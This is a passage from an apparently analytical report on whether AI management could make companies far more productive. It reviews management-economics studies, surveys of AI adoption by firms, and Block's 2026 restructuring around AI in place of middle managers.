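One reason is that companies are much harder to study than interviews. In PSG's experiment, researchers had tens of thousands of applications to compare and learned within weeks whether a new employee had stayed. A company chooses its main market perhaps once in several years, and the results of that choice may take just as long to appear.

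Companies also differ enormously in size. If the standard deviation of revenue across firms were as large as the average, researchers would need about 1,570 firms under AI direction and as many under human direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. They would need fewer if they adjusted for each firm's earlier revenue, as Otis and colleagues did.

A chain with several hundred similar shops would be a more practical place to start. An AI agent could write a yearly plan for every shop, covering its products, prices, staff and budget. In a third of the shops, chosen at random, the plan would be binding within legal and safety limits. In another third, the human manager could change it, and in the rest, the manager would plan without AI. If shops with binding plans earned more than shops whose managers could change them, Ngo would be right that the human veto costs money,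 at least at the level of a shop. If they earned less, Drexler's executives would have a good argument for keeping the veto.

Finding out whether the advantage compounds would take longer, but researchers could look for this by returning to the 515 startups every year. If the startups that saw the case studies still earn about 1.9 times as much as the others in 2029, the lesson gave them a one-time gain but not a faster growth rate. If the ratio has risen to three and then to five, they are growing faster than the others. A shrinking ratio would be harder to interpret, because the other startups will have heard about many of the same ideas by then.

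## How much good management is worth

Economists have measured how much management matters in companies that people run. Their estimates give a rough idea of what a company would gain if AI managed it as well as the best people do.

In principle, there is a lot to gain. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The industries are narrowly defined, so this roughly compares one bread factory with another. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five in China and India.

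These leads last for years but tend to shrink. By Syverson's figures, a plant that is 10% ahead one year is typically about 6% to 8% ahead the next. Part of the shrinkage probably comes from errors in the data, which make some plants look better than they are for a year. Still, a company-level intelligence explosion needs a lead that widens, and leads in manufacturing usually shrink.

Better managers are only one possible reason for the gap, since measured productivity also reflects skilled workers, newer machines and luck. Most studies measure a plant's output by its revenue because they don't know how much it physically made, so a plant that can overcharge its customers looks efficient.

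### Scoring management by telephone

Separating management from the rest requires measuring it directly. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) did this for 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and its method became the World Management Survey. An interviewer talks to a factory manager by phone for about 45 minutes and scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The practices cover how the firm monitors its work, what targets it sets, and how it hires, promotes and rewards people.

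The interviewer asks open questions, because a manager asked whether the factory checks production every day could simply say yes. The first question is how the manager monitors production, and later ones cover what the factory measures and whether a visitor could see how each worker was doing. Managers don't know they are being scored, and interviewers know nothing about the firm's results, so high profits can't influence the score.

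As a check, a second interviewer spoke to a different plant manager at 222 of the firms. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement is error, and some reflects real differences between plants in the same company. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 35,000 American factories with the US Census Bureau for *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019) and found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm.

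The survey covers monitoring, hiring, pay and the target-setting part of planning well. It includes little about which products a company should make or which markets it should enter, so we can't use it to estimate what better strategy would be worth.

### From scores to productivity

By 2014, the survey had reached more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. In *Management as a Technology?* (2016), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen used the scores to estimate how much of the productivity gap comes from management. Most of the variation in scores (77%) was between firms in the same country and industry.

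A firm whose management score is one standard deviation above average produces about 37% more per worker. Some of that advantage may come from well-managed firms having more machines and better-educated staff. Adjusting for such differences reduces it to about 16%, and a method that also adjusts for firms investing more when business is good gives about 11%. Bloom and colleagues settled on 10%, the figure from a randomised experiment in India.

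American firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles of management are 2.55 standard deviations apart. If each standard deviation raises productivity by 10%, management accounts for 25.5 percentage points of a productivity gap of about 90%, or 28% of it. In eight other countries, the average share was 19%. Comparing logarithms instead, which arguably makes more sense because productivity advantages multiply, raises the American share to about 37%. In the census survey, which used different data, management accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending or workers' skills.

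Management accounts for about 30% of the productivity gap between the United States and other countries on average, though only 6% for Zambia and as much as 52% for France. Greek productivity was 37.5% below the American level. Raising Greek management to the American standard, an improvement of 1.3 standard deviations, would increase Greek productivity by about 13%.

All these shares depend heavily on the Indian experiment, because they are calculated as if a better score were worth as much in France as in an Indian weaving mill. If a one-standard-deviation better score were worth only 5% in countries where most firms are already well run, management's share would be half as large there.

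### Seventeen textile firms in Mumbai

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested whether better management causes higher productivity. The study began in 2008 with 17 textile firms around Mumbai, which had 28 plants. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, the average firm had about 270 employees and annual sales of $7.5 million, which put it in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers. Even so, the factory floors were often dirty, and many yarn stores had no formal system. So much cloth came out with oil stains, broken threads or the wrong colour that 19% of the workforce did nothing but check and mend it.

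An international consulting firm spent about 15 days on each plant, setting up measurements of output, quality, stock and energy use, and recommending changes. The researchers had randomly chosen 11 of the firms to get more help. For the next four months, the consultants spent about 15 days a month on each of those firms' plants, introducing 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. For example, the plants began to record every defect by type, analyse the records daily, and reward workers and managers for good performance. After that, all 17 firms got a little advice each month in return for supplying data.

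Defects fell by about half in the plants that got the extra help, and their machines stood idle less often. Output rose by 9.4% and productivity by about 17% in the first year. If both figures cover the same period, the plants made more cloth with about 6% less input. J-PAL estimates that profit rose by around $325,000 per plant per year. Within three years, the firms that got the help had also opened more plants than the others.

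The comparison firms also received a diagnosis and recommendations, so the experiment measures the value of help carrying them out. If the recommendations alone did some good, better management is worth more than 17%. But 17 firms is a small sample, and these firms had a lot to improve. The treatment was also unusually intensive, at about 75 days of consulting per plant. IZA World of Labor's *Managerial quality and worker productivity in developing countries* reports that most training programmes for very small firms have only modest effects.

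The owners seem to have missed out on so much profit mainly because they lacked information. Many had never heard of practices such as daily factory meetings, and they didn't think simpler ones, such as recording defects, would raise profits. AI could help a great deal, because it can supply such information for far less than 75 days of consulting costs. Competition hadn't driven the worst firms out of business. Bloom and colleagues think that limits on managers' time kept better firms from taking over the worst firms' work, much as Penrose's theory would predict.

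### What was left after nine years

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but their management practices were still well ahead of those in the comparison plants. Two of the most common reasons firms gave for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors had too little time.

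*Management as a Technology?* treats management as a kind of capital that wears out, and estimates that a firm loses 12.9% of it every year unless it invests in more. At that rate, half is gone after five years. The Indian plants lost their new practices more slowly, at about 7% a year. An AI system that kept recording defects after the plant manager resigned might prevent much of this loss. That would be an advantage over human management even if the AI had no better ideas about how to run a mill.

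Many of the practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few to other firms in the study. This is some of the best evidence that a company could keep a management advantage to itself for years. In the experiment on 515 startups, founders did gain from learning how other companies used AI, but they learned it from case studies that researchers showed them. The weavers had nobody to show them what their rivals did. If AI advisers tell every company about the best practices they know of, good management will probably spread much faster than it did in Mumbai.

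### How much one leader matters

The survey measures a company's routines, but a chief executive's value may lie more in a few large decisions. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for the influence of individuals by following just over 500 top managers who had worked at more than one large American firm, for at least three years each. If different companies start buying rivals after the same manager arrives, the manager is probably the reason.

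Bertrand and Schoar began with a statistical model that accounted for differences between firms. Adding the managers' identities to the model explained, on average, over four percentage points more of the variation in company decisions. Individual managers mattered most for decisions such as acquisitions, dividends and cost cutting. Some managers' firms also performed better than others', and those managers earned more.

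But luck can produce the same pattern. A manager who joins a company just before two good years will look talented. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and found generally weaker effects. They then randomised which managers had worked at which firms and when, and the made-up careers seemed to matter about as much as the real ones. Leaders may still differ a great deal, but this method doesn't reliably distinguish a leader's style from chance.

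Illness provides a cleaner test because chief executives usually fall ill for reasons unrelated to the company. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon studied Danish firms whose chief executives had gone into hospital. Profitability and investment fell, especially at growing and family-controlled firms, whereas the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. So companies do worse while their chief executive is away, but the study doesn't measure how much better an excellent chief executive is than an average one.

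For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Oriana Bandiera and colleagues collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used an algorithm to sort the executives into two types by how they spent their time. "Leaders" held high-level meetings with people from several departments, while "managers" had more individual meetings with people from core functions such as production. Firms that hired leaders did better, but a new chief executive took about three years to make a difference. The researchers attributed the gap to some firms having the wrong type of chief executive for their needs, not to leaders being better for every firm.

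This complicates Patel's idea of copying one excellent AI executive thousands of times. Each copy would have to adapt to its part of the company, and the company might need years to learn whether the copies had adapted well. Trials like Andon Labs' 77-hour test are much too short to show this.

Better management produces results sooner at lower levels of a company. *The Value of Bosses* (2015), by Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton, used a service company's records of how much its workers produced under different supervisors. Replacing a supervisor from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by at least 11%, more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. That is a large gain from changing one person, but again a team can make it only once.

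### When the best firms stay small

An economy can also become more productive if badly run firms shrink and well-run ones grow. Suppose an extra loom adds $30,000 a year to one mill's output and $10,000 to another's. Moving a loom from the second mill to the first raises their combined output by $20,000 a year, although neither mill has improved. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Hsieh and Klenow estimated that if labour and capital were as well allocated as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would be 30% to 50% higher in China and 40% to 60% higher in India.

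Later research cast doubt on the size of these gains. Hsieh and Klenow inferred misallocation from differences in revenue per unit of input, but some of those differences come from data errors. If a mill forgets to report half its looms, the rest look twice as productive. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (2021), Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane proposed a correction that reduced the potential gains by 20% for India and 60% for the United States. A gap can also exist without misallocation, such as when a new factory hasn't reached full production.

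Even if the gains are large, a single company can't easily capture them, because it would have to own both mills, or take the second mill's customers and hire its workers. The survey data suggest that how much a well-managed firm can grow depends on its location. In the United States, a firm that scores one standard deviation higher on management has about 268 more employees, compared with only about 69 more in southern Europe. Bloom and colleagues also found a weaker link between management and size in countries with stricter employment rules and higher trade costs. An automated firm might therefore be much better run than its rivals and still not outgrow them.

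The same data are relevant to Critch's argument that competition will force companies to hand control to AI. Firms in more competitive industries are only slightly better managed. When competition, measured by profit margins, is one standard deviation stronger, management is 0.06 standard deviations better, which would raise productivity by about 0.6%. Competition could force this change faster if AI gave some firms a much larger advantage than good management does now. But the survey suggests that badly managed firms can survive for a long time.

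### Ten years of catching up

Suppose AI could bring a plant from the 10th percentile of productivity up to the 90th over ten years. The plant's output would rise to 1.92 times its original level with the same inputs, and

1.92^(1/10) ≈ 1.067

so it would grow by about 7% a year. In the eleventh year, this growth would stop, because the plant would have nothing left to catch up on.

That also overstates the effect of management, since much of the gap has other causes. The table shows what plants would gain by closing the whole gap and by closing only the gap in management, at 10% per standard deviation. It assumes the middle plant is halfway between the other two in proportional terms.

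| Where the plant starts | Total gain from closing the whole gap | Growth per year for ten years | Total gain from closing the management gap | Growth per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 92% | 6.7% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 39% | 3.3% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 90th percentile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are level effects. A faster transition would raise the growth rate while it lasted, but not the total gain. If the worst plant caught up in two years instead of ten, it would grow by 39% a year and then stop. To get a growth effect, the company would have to use its better management to find further improvements fast enough to offset their increasing difficulty.

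The gains are smallest for firms that are already well run. A technology company with a realistic chance of becoming fully general is probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. AI management that only matched the best human practice would help a struggling textile mill more than it would help Google, so it would tend to narrow the gap between companies.

AI could also save money by replacing managers, even if it managed no better than they do. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that managers' pay is 5% to 21% of firms' total costs, depending on how many senior employees count as managers. Like the savings from a flatter hierarchy, this gain would come only once.

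### If AI can do better than the best managers

The table treats the best human-run plants as the upper limit of good management, but AI might manage much better than that. A plant manager can inspect a few looms an hour, while software could monitor all of them continuously and change the maintenance plan whenever a thread broke. Most of this improvement wouldn't show up in the survey, because a firm can't score above 5.

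Going beyond human practice would have to help a great deal, however, to change a company's prospects on its own. At 10% per standard deviation, a plant at the 90th percentile would need to improve by more than seven further standard deviations to double its output:

ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3

That is nearly three times the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Nobody knows whether the 10% would hold so far outside the range of ordinary firms. Returns might diminish once a factory has hardly any defects left to prevent, or they might rise if very good monitoring made it possible to organise the factory in an entirely new way.

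The larger omission is probably strategy, which the survey doesn't measure and the studies of chief executives measure poorly. A company may gain more from dropping a product nobody wants than from any improvement in how it makes that product. If AI is exceptionally good at choosing what to do, the estimates in the table could be much too low.

There is better evidence that AI could help a company apply its own best practices everywhere. Factories owned by foreign multinationals score well on management in almost every country, so a company can transfer good management between its sites. Yet the American census survey found large differences between plants of the same firm. Giving every plant the same AI manager could remove some of those differences, but the gains would end once all the plants matched the best one.

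### If the gain depends on people

The estimates could also overstate what AI would achieve, because human managers may get results in ways that software can't copy. The consultants in Mumbai spent weeks with each plant and had the owner's permission to change things. An AI system that emailed the same 38 recommendations might have achieved much less. In the Kenyan trial, the weaker businesses, which had the most to gain from good management, did worse because of the AI advice.

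Badly run firms often give few people the authority to make decisions. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues observe in *Why Do Firms in Developing Countries Have Low Productivity?* that owners in developing countries tend to make almost all major decisions themselves because they fear that their managers will steal from them. The owner's limited time then limits how large the firm can grow. Trust and delegation are linked in richer countries too. One study listed in the World Management Survey's *Original Papers* looked at almost 4,000 firms and found that those headquartered in high-trust regions were significantly more likely to let local plant managers decide on investment, hiring, production and sales.

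AI might relax this limit, since an AI would gain nothing by stealing yarn. An owner who would never let a hired manager sign contracts might let an AI do so within a budget. But the owner would have to trust the AI's judgment and honesty, as well as whoever supplied and maintained it. In a region where people expect outsiders to cheat them, an AI from a foreign company might get no more authority than a hired manager.

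An AI manager would also need local knowledge, because good practice isn't the same everywhere. Bloom and colleagues found that industries with a lot of machinery put relatively more effort into monitoring and targets, while those that do a lot of research put more into managing people. An AI that had learned to run weaving mills by counting defects might do harm in a laboratory, where most experiments fail and penalising every failure would discourage people from trying anything new.

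## Surveys and statistics on AI in firms

Surveys cover far more companies than any experiment, so they can show whether AI has changed ordinary businesses yet. But most ask only whether a firm uses AI, not whether AI manages any part of it.

Some of the newest figures come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

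These numbers depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. A baker who used a chatbot to write a job advertisement might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, so a small change in the figures after that date may mean very little.

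*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses in Britain by phone between January and April 2026. The share using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

Figures on AI agents are more relevant to management. In an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%, so the gap grew from five percentage points to 18. Large firms might be starting to pull ahead, but many of these agents write software and don't direct anyone's work.

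### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about AI's effects on their own firms. Responses were collected between November 2025 and January 2026 through existing business surveys run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British surveys recruit executives by phone, confirm their jobs and don't pay them. By one estimate, impostors can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

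| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Executives' own use per week | 1.7 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| No effect on employment in the past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain in the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

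The American figure of 78% is more than four times what the Census Bureau found at about the same time. Bank of England slides attribute such differences to the questions, the timing, the choice of firms and who answers. Firm size can't fully explain the gap, because only about 30% of the largest firms in the Census survey reported using AI in early 2026. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robots and machine learning, which may have reminded them of uses they would overlook when answering a yes-or-no question about the last two weeks.

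The most common use of AI was generating text, at 41% of firms. Among executives, 28% didn't use AI at all in a typical week and 41% used it for up to an hour. This looks much more like help with documents than automated management, although hours are an imperfect measure of delegation, since an agent that reorders stock overnight takes up very little of anyone's time. Use is also growing quickly: British executives' average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

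On average, executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and had hardly affected employment. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year, and to cut jobs by 0.7%. Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate, a firm could gain the same 1.4% by improving its management by a seventh of a standard deviation.

These executives have usually been good at forecasting their firms' sales and staffing a year ahead, but they have no similar record of forecasting AI's effects. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), American executives predicted that AI would reduce jobs at their firms by 1.2%, while American workers predicted a 0.5% increase.

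Expectations of job cuts seem to be spreading. About 26% of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* expected AI to reduce employment within three years. In an October 2026 poll by the accounting firm Deloitte, 52% of British finance chiefs expected AI to cut headcount (The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026)). But Deloitte polls mostly large businesses, and large firms expected bigger cuts in the earlier survey.

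Few firms had made such cuts by early 2026. In a Census Bureau survey, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, 5.4% had reported an increase or a decrease, although only about 5% were using AI. Some of those answers were probably mistakes, or came from firms that used AI in ways the Bureau's narrower question about AI use did not cover.

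### Losses first, gains later

Executives' impressions can be wrong, so it helps to compare firms' results. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses, using Census Bureau surveys on AI use in 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first after businesses adopted AI and grew later, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

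Plants that used one standard deviation more AI had 1.33% lower total factor productivity in the short run, after controlling for many other differences. A second method, which focuses on plants that could adopt AI because they had the skills, gives a loss of about 44%. McElheran and colleagues don't consider this loss typical, because the method leaves out digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway. Plants adopting AI also built up more half-finished stock, bought more robots and cut staff, so the losses seem to come from real disruption, not just poor accounting.

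Productivity fell most at older plants. Dropping structured management practices that had worked for them, of the kind the World Management Survey scores, can explain about half of their loss. For example, a factory might stop holding daily meetings about defects because it expects the new software to find them. A company that replaces good management with AI before the AI can do the same job may be worse off for years.

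Businesses that survived the early losses did better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These comparisons somewhat overstate AI's benefits because they exclude firms that the early losses drove out of business.

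Plants that didn't use AI were also about 40% more productive per worker if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. That estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss, so its exact size is doubtful. But if firms pass the benefits of AI between their plants, a large company could gain from an experiment at one site without its rivals learning anything.

All of this predates ChatGPT and AI agents. The AI in these factories made predictions, recommendations or decisions, for example by spotting defects in photographs of finished products. An agent that works with a plant's existing software might cause less disruption, or it might cause more by changing how the whole plant runs.

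### Smaller startups, and more of them

New companies have fewer routines to disrupt. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with 11 employees on average. The researchers estimated what share of each startup's work generative AI could affect, based on the jobs its staff held just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then compared startups with high and low shares before and after the release.

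| Outcome | Change linked to greater exposure |
|---|---|
| Employment, if AI could affect every task | 8% lower |
| Contributions to software projects | 64% higher |
| Chance of being in the top quarter for sales | 20% higher |
| Chance of receiving venture capital | 21% higher |
| Average first investment by venture capital firms | 12% smaller |
| Number of their investments | 7% higher |
| New startups formed in exposed markets | 6% more |
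| Average size of startups in those markets | 4% smaller |

AI could affect about 31% of the average startup's tasks. If job losses are proportional to that share, the average startup lost about 2.5% of its jobs. The cuts fell mainly on junior staff and on people who carried out plans rather than made them. New startups created about as many jobs as existing ones lost. Founders who could code made the deepest cuts. Whether a founder had started a company before made no clear difference.

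Exposure measures how much a startup could use AI rather than how much it did, although exposed startups also advertised more jobs involving generative AI. The sales data cover fewer than half of the startups and the software data only a fifth. More contributions to software projects don't necessarily mean a better product. Still, the results agree with the trial of 515 startups, in which firms that learned where to use AI earned more without wanting to hire more people.

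The share of managerial and senior jobs in exposed markets rose by 0.5 percentage points. In the 2041 scenario, by contrast, managers are among the first to lose their jobs. The startups look more like the firms in Ide and Talamàs's model of basic AI, which become smaller and more numerous.

But a startup with 11 employees has few managers to remove, so large companies would be a better test. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 workers, widening the span of control from 8 to 50 would reduce managers from 12.5% of the staff to 2%. If companies employing a tenth of all workers did this, managers' share of employment would fall by about one percentage point, twice the size of the change among startups, which was an increase. Data based on job titles could still miss this drop, because a company can take away managers' teams and let them keep their titles.

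### Four explanations for small effects

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also concluded that AI had contributed little to productivity growth across the American economy, and that a recent pickup probably had older causes. Their analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, was mostly completed in June 2026. There are several possible explanations for AI's small contribution, and they have different implications for later data.

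Firms may still be reorganising, as the factories were. If so, companies that adopted AI in 2023 should eventually outperform similar companies that adopted it in 2026, especially if the early adopters redesigned their work around it. The newer adopters should do worse for a while and then recover. If the early adopters still have no advantage by 2029, reorganisation will be hard to defend as the explanation.

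Poor measurement could also hide gains that firms have already made. In an Atlanta and Richmond Fed survey of nearly 750 executives in late 2025 and early 2026, measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, 2026). If a bakery uses AI to make better bread but sells the same number of loaves at the same price, its sales per employee don't change. Researchers could test this explanation by matching records of AI use with physical output and quality. If it is right, they should find gains in 2025 that the revenue figures missed. But executives may just be too optimistic. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity.

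Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which include much of management. On this view, a company could finish reorganising and still have to wait for a regulator to change a rule or for customers to accept a decision without a human signature. Gains should then follow changes in rules and working habits, and differ widely between industries that use the same models. A jump in productivity across many industries within months of a better model's release, without such changes, would count against their argument.

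The gains may also be small because AI doesn't help much. If so, even firms that have used it heavily for years will gain only a per cent or two, however carefully researchers measure. The surveys can't establish this yet, because most firms hardly use it. American workers in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If that work gets done 25% faster than it otherwise would, each worker gains

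1.8 × 0.25 = 0.45 hours

a week, or about 1.1% of a 40-hour week, and the firm still has to turn that time into sales. Such light use could explain most of the small effect by itself. It leaves open why firms use AI so little, and slow reorganisation and slow institutions are both plausible answers.

Much of the evidence is also out of date. Executives surveyed in late 2025 about the previous three years were mostly judging chatbots, not the agents that developers sold in 2026. More executives may report an effect in later surveys, which Yotzov and colleagues planned to run twice a year from 2026.

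### What an average can hide

The surveys are good evidence that AI had not transformed ordinary companies by early 2026. They also suggest that competition wasn't yet forcing most firms to hand over control to AI, as it does in Critch's darker scenarios. But they can't rule out an explosion in one company.

If AI made one of 6,000 firms ten times as productive and the others didn't change, the average gain would be only 0.15%. *Firm Data on AI* would show a gain of only about 0.001 percentage points, because executives chose among five broad answers and every gain above 5% was counted as 7.5%. The firm's executive would probably not be in the sample anyway, since the American survey covered only about 1,100 firms.

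Carollo and colleagues found that companies that make AI models had grown extremely fast and produced a noticeable share of the software industry's output, even though AI had barely affected economy-wide productivity. This growth doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, because it may come from investment and new customers.

The Census Bureau is well placed to look for an explosion because it surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks. But it would have to publish results for the most extreme firms, or at least the growth of the top 1%, without identifying them.

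## Companies that cut managers, and posts the law reserves for people

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, is the best-known company to credit AI with letting it do without managers. On 26 February 2026, it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools let a much smaller team do more. A month later, he published a plan to run the company without permanent middle managers.

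### Block's plan

Dorsey wrote the plan with Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* begins with the Roman army, where each group of eight soldiers sharing a tent had a leader. Dorsey and Botha argue that large organisations have needed layers of management ever since, because one person can direct only three to eight others. In their view, these layers mostly carry information up and down.

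Block's staff work remotely, so most of what they decide, discuss or build leaves a record. AI would read these records and keep an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the money goes. Dorsey and Botha call this the company world model. A second model would describe customers, based on what they buy, borrow and repay.

Another part of the system would combine Block's basic services into offers for particular customers. For example, it could offer a restaurant a short loan before a slow season, with repayments that fit the restaurant's takings, even if no product manager had planned such an offer. If the system needed a service that Block lacked, Block would know what to build next.

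The staff would have three roles. Individual contributors build and run one part of the system. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem, such as why certain merchants keep leaving, for perhaps 90 days, and can take people from other teams to solve it. Player-coaches help colleagues develop while still writing code or designing products. People would also still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and choices where a mistake could destroy the company.

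| Management function | Who would do it at Block |
|---|---|
| Planning | Directly responsible individuals, guided by what the system finds it can't offer |
| Allocation | Directly responsible individuals, who can draw on other teams |
| Passing on information | The company world model |
| Monitoring | Mostly the company world model |
| Hiring and pay | Player-coaches develop people, but the plan doesn't cover who hires them or sets their pay |
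| Answering to owners | Not covered |

The plan is most convincing on how information would be passed along and weakest on how people and resources would be allocated. If two people with full authority over their own problems want the same five engineers, someone has to choose between them, and in most companies that is their shared boss. Monitoring could also be harder than it seems, because staff who know that AI reads their messages have a reason to tailor them. A team with a failing project may describe it as favorably to the AI as it would to a manager.

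Dorsey and Botha say Block is at an early stage and parts of the new structure will probably break. Some management work may also return in another form. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, expects companies to list AI agents on their organisation charts, as Rogelberg reports in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026). She says people will have to develop the agents over time and explain goals to them, which resembles a manager's job.

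### What happened at Block

Block's profits rose after the cuts. Adjusted operating income was $923 million in the third quarter, up from $480 million a year earlier (Shaju and Srivastava, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits almost all of the increase to Cash App's lending, which grew by 40%. That explanation seems to leave out the smaller wage bill. Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year. If the full saving had taken effect by the third quarter, it would account for nearly half of the $443 million increase.

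Neither explanation requires AI to have managed anything, since lending more and paying fewer people would raise profit for a while even at a company run entirely by human managers. Some of the profit may also be temporary, because Block's losses on loans and transactions rose by 65.6%, and the adjusted figure leaves out large legal costs.

Ahuja has answered sceptics with a different number. Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, quotes her as telling them to "look at the data" on gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But this number goes up whenever a company dismisses people faster than it loses business. Block's latest forecast for 2026 implies that gross profit was about $10.35 billion in 2025. With no growth at all, 6,000 employees would have brought that to

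$10.35 billion / 6,000 ≈ $1.7 million

each. Most of the doubling is therefore a result of the cuts themselves. The useful thing the figure does show is that Block could lose two-fifths of its staff without its gross profit collapsing within the year.

The evidence about programming is more direct. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that each engineer made over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as everyone else, the total number of changes rose by about half. An AI system called Builderbot made 15% of the changes, with people giving only the final approval. Changes also caused far fewer faults than a year earlier, which Block attributes partly to AI and partly to a wider effort to make its software more reliable. Block has published no comparable results on whether its world model detects a stuck project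 sooner than a manager would.

Block cut jobs again in November, although Dorsey had argued in February for one large cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and training content, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. The notice to staff mentioned better tools for routine tasks but not AI specifically. The second round could mean that the tools kept improving, or that the first round hadn't produced the company Dorsey wanted.

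Dorsey and Botha also claim a compounding effect, in which more transactions give Block a better model of its customers and a better model brings in more transactions. But Block expects its gross profit growth to slow from 22% in 2026 to 15% in 2027. One slower year wouldn't disprove the claim, but a company-level intelligence explosion would require growth to speed up.

Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reports that Dorsey thinks other businesses can copy Block's strategy. According to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), Block began selling Builderlab in November. Builderlab is based on Block's internal tools and lets people and AI agents work together. Block also offers its merchants Managerbot, which warns them when food or staff costs are rising. If these products work, other companies will also get the benefits of AI management.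 Block would still have its transaction data, which is much harder to copy.

### Meta asks for managers again

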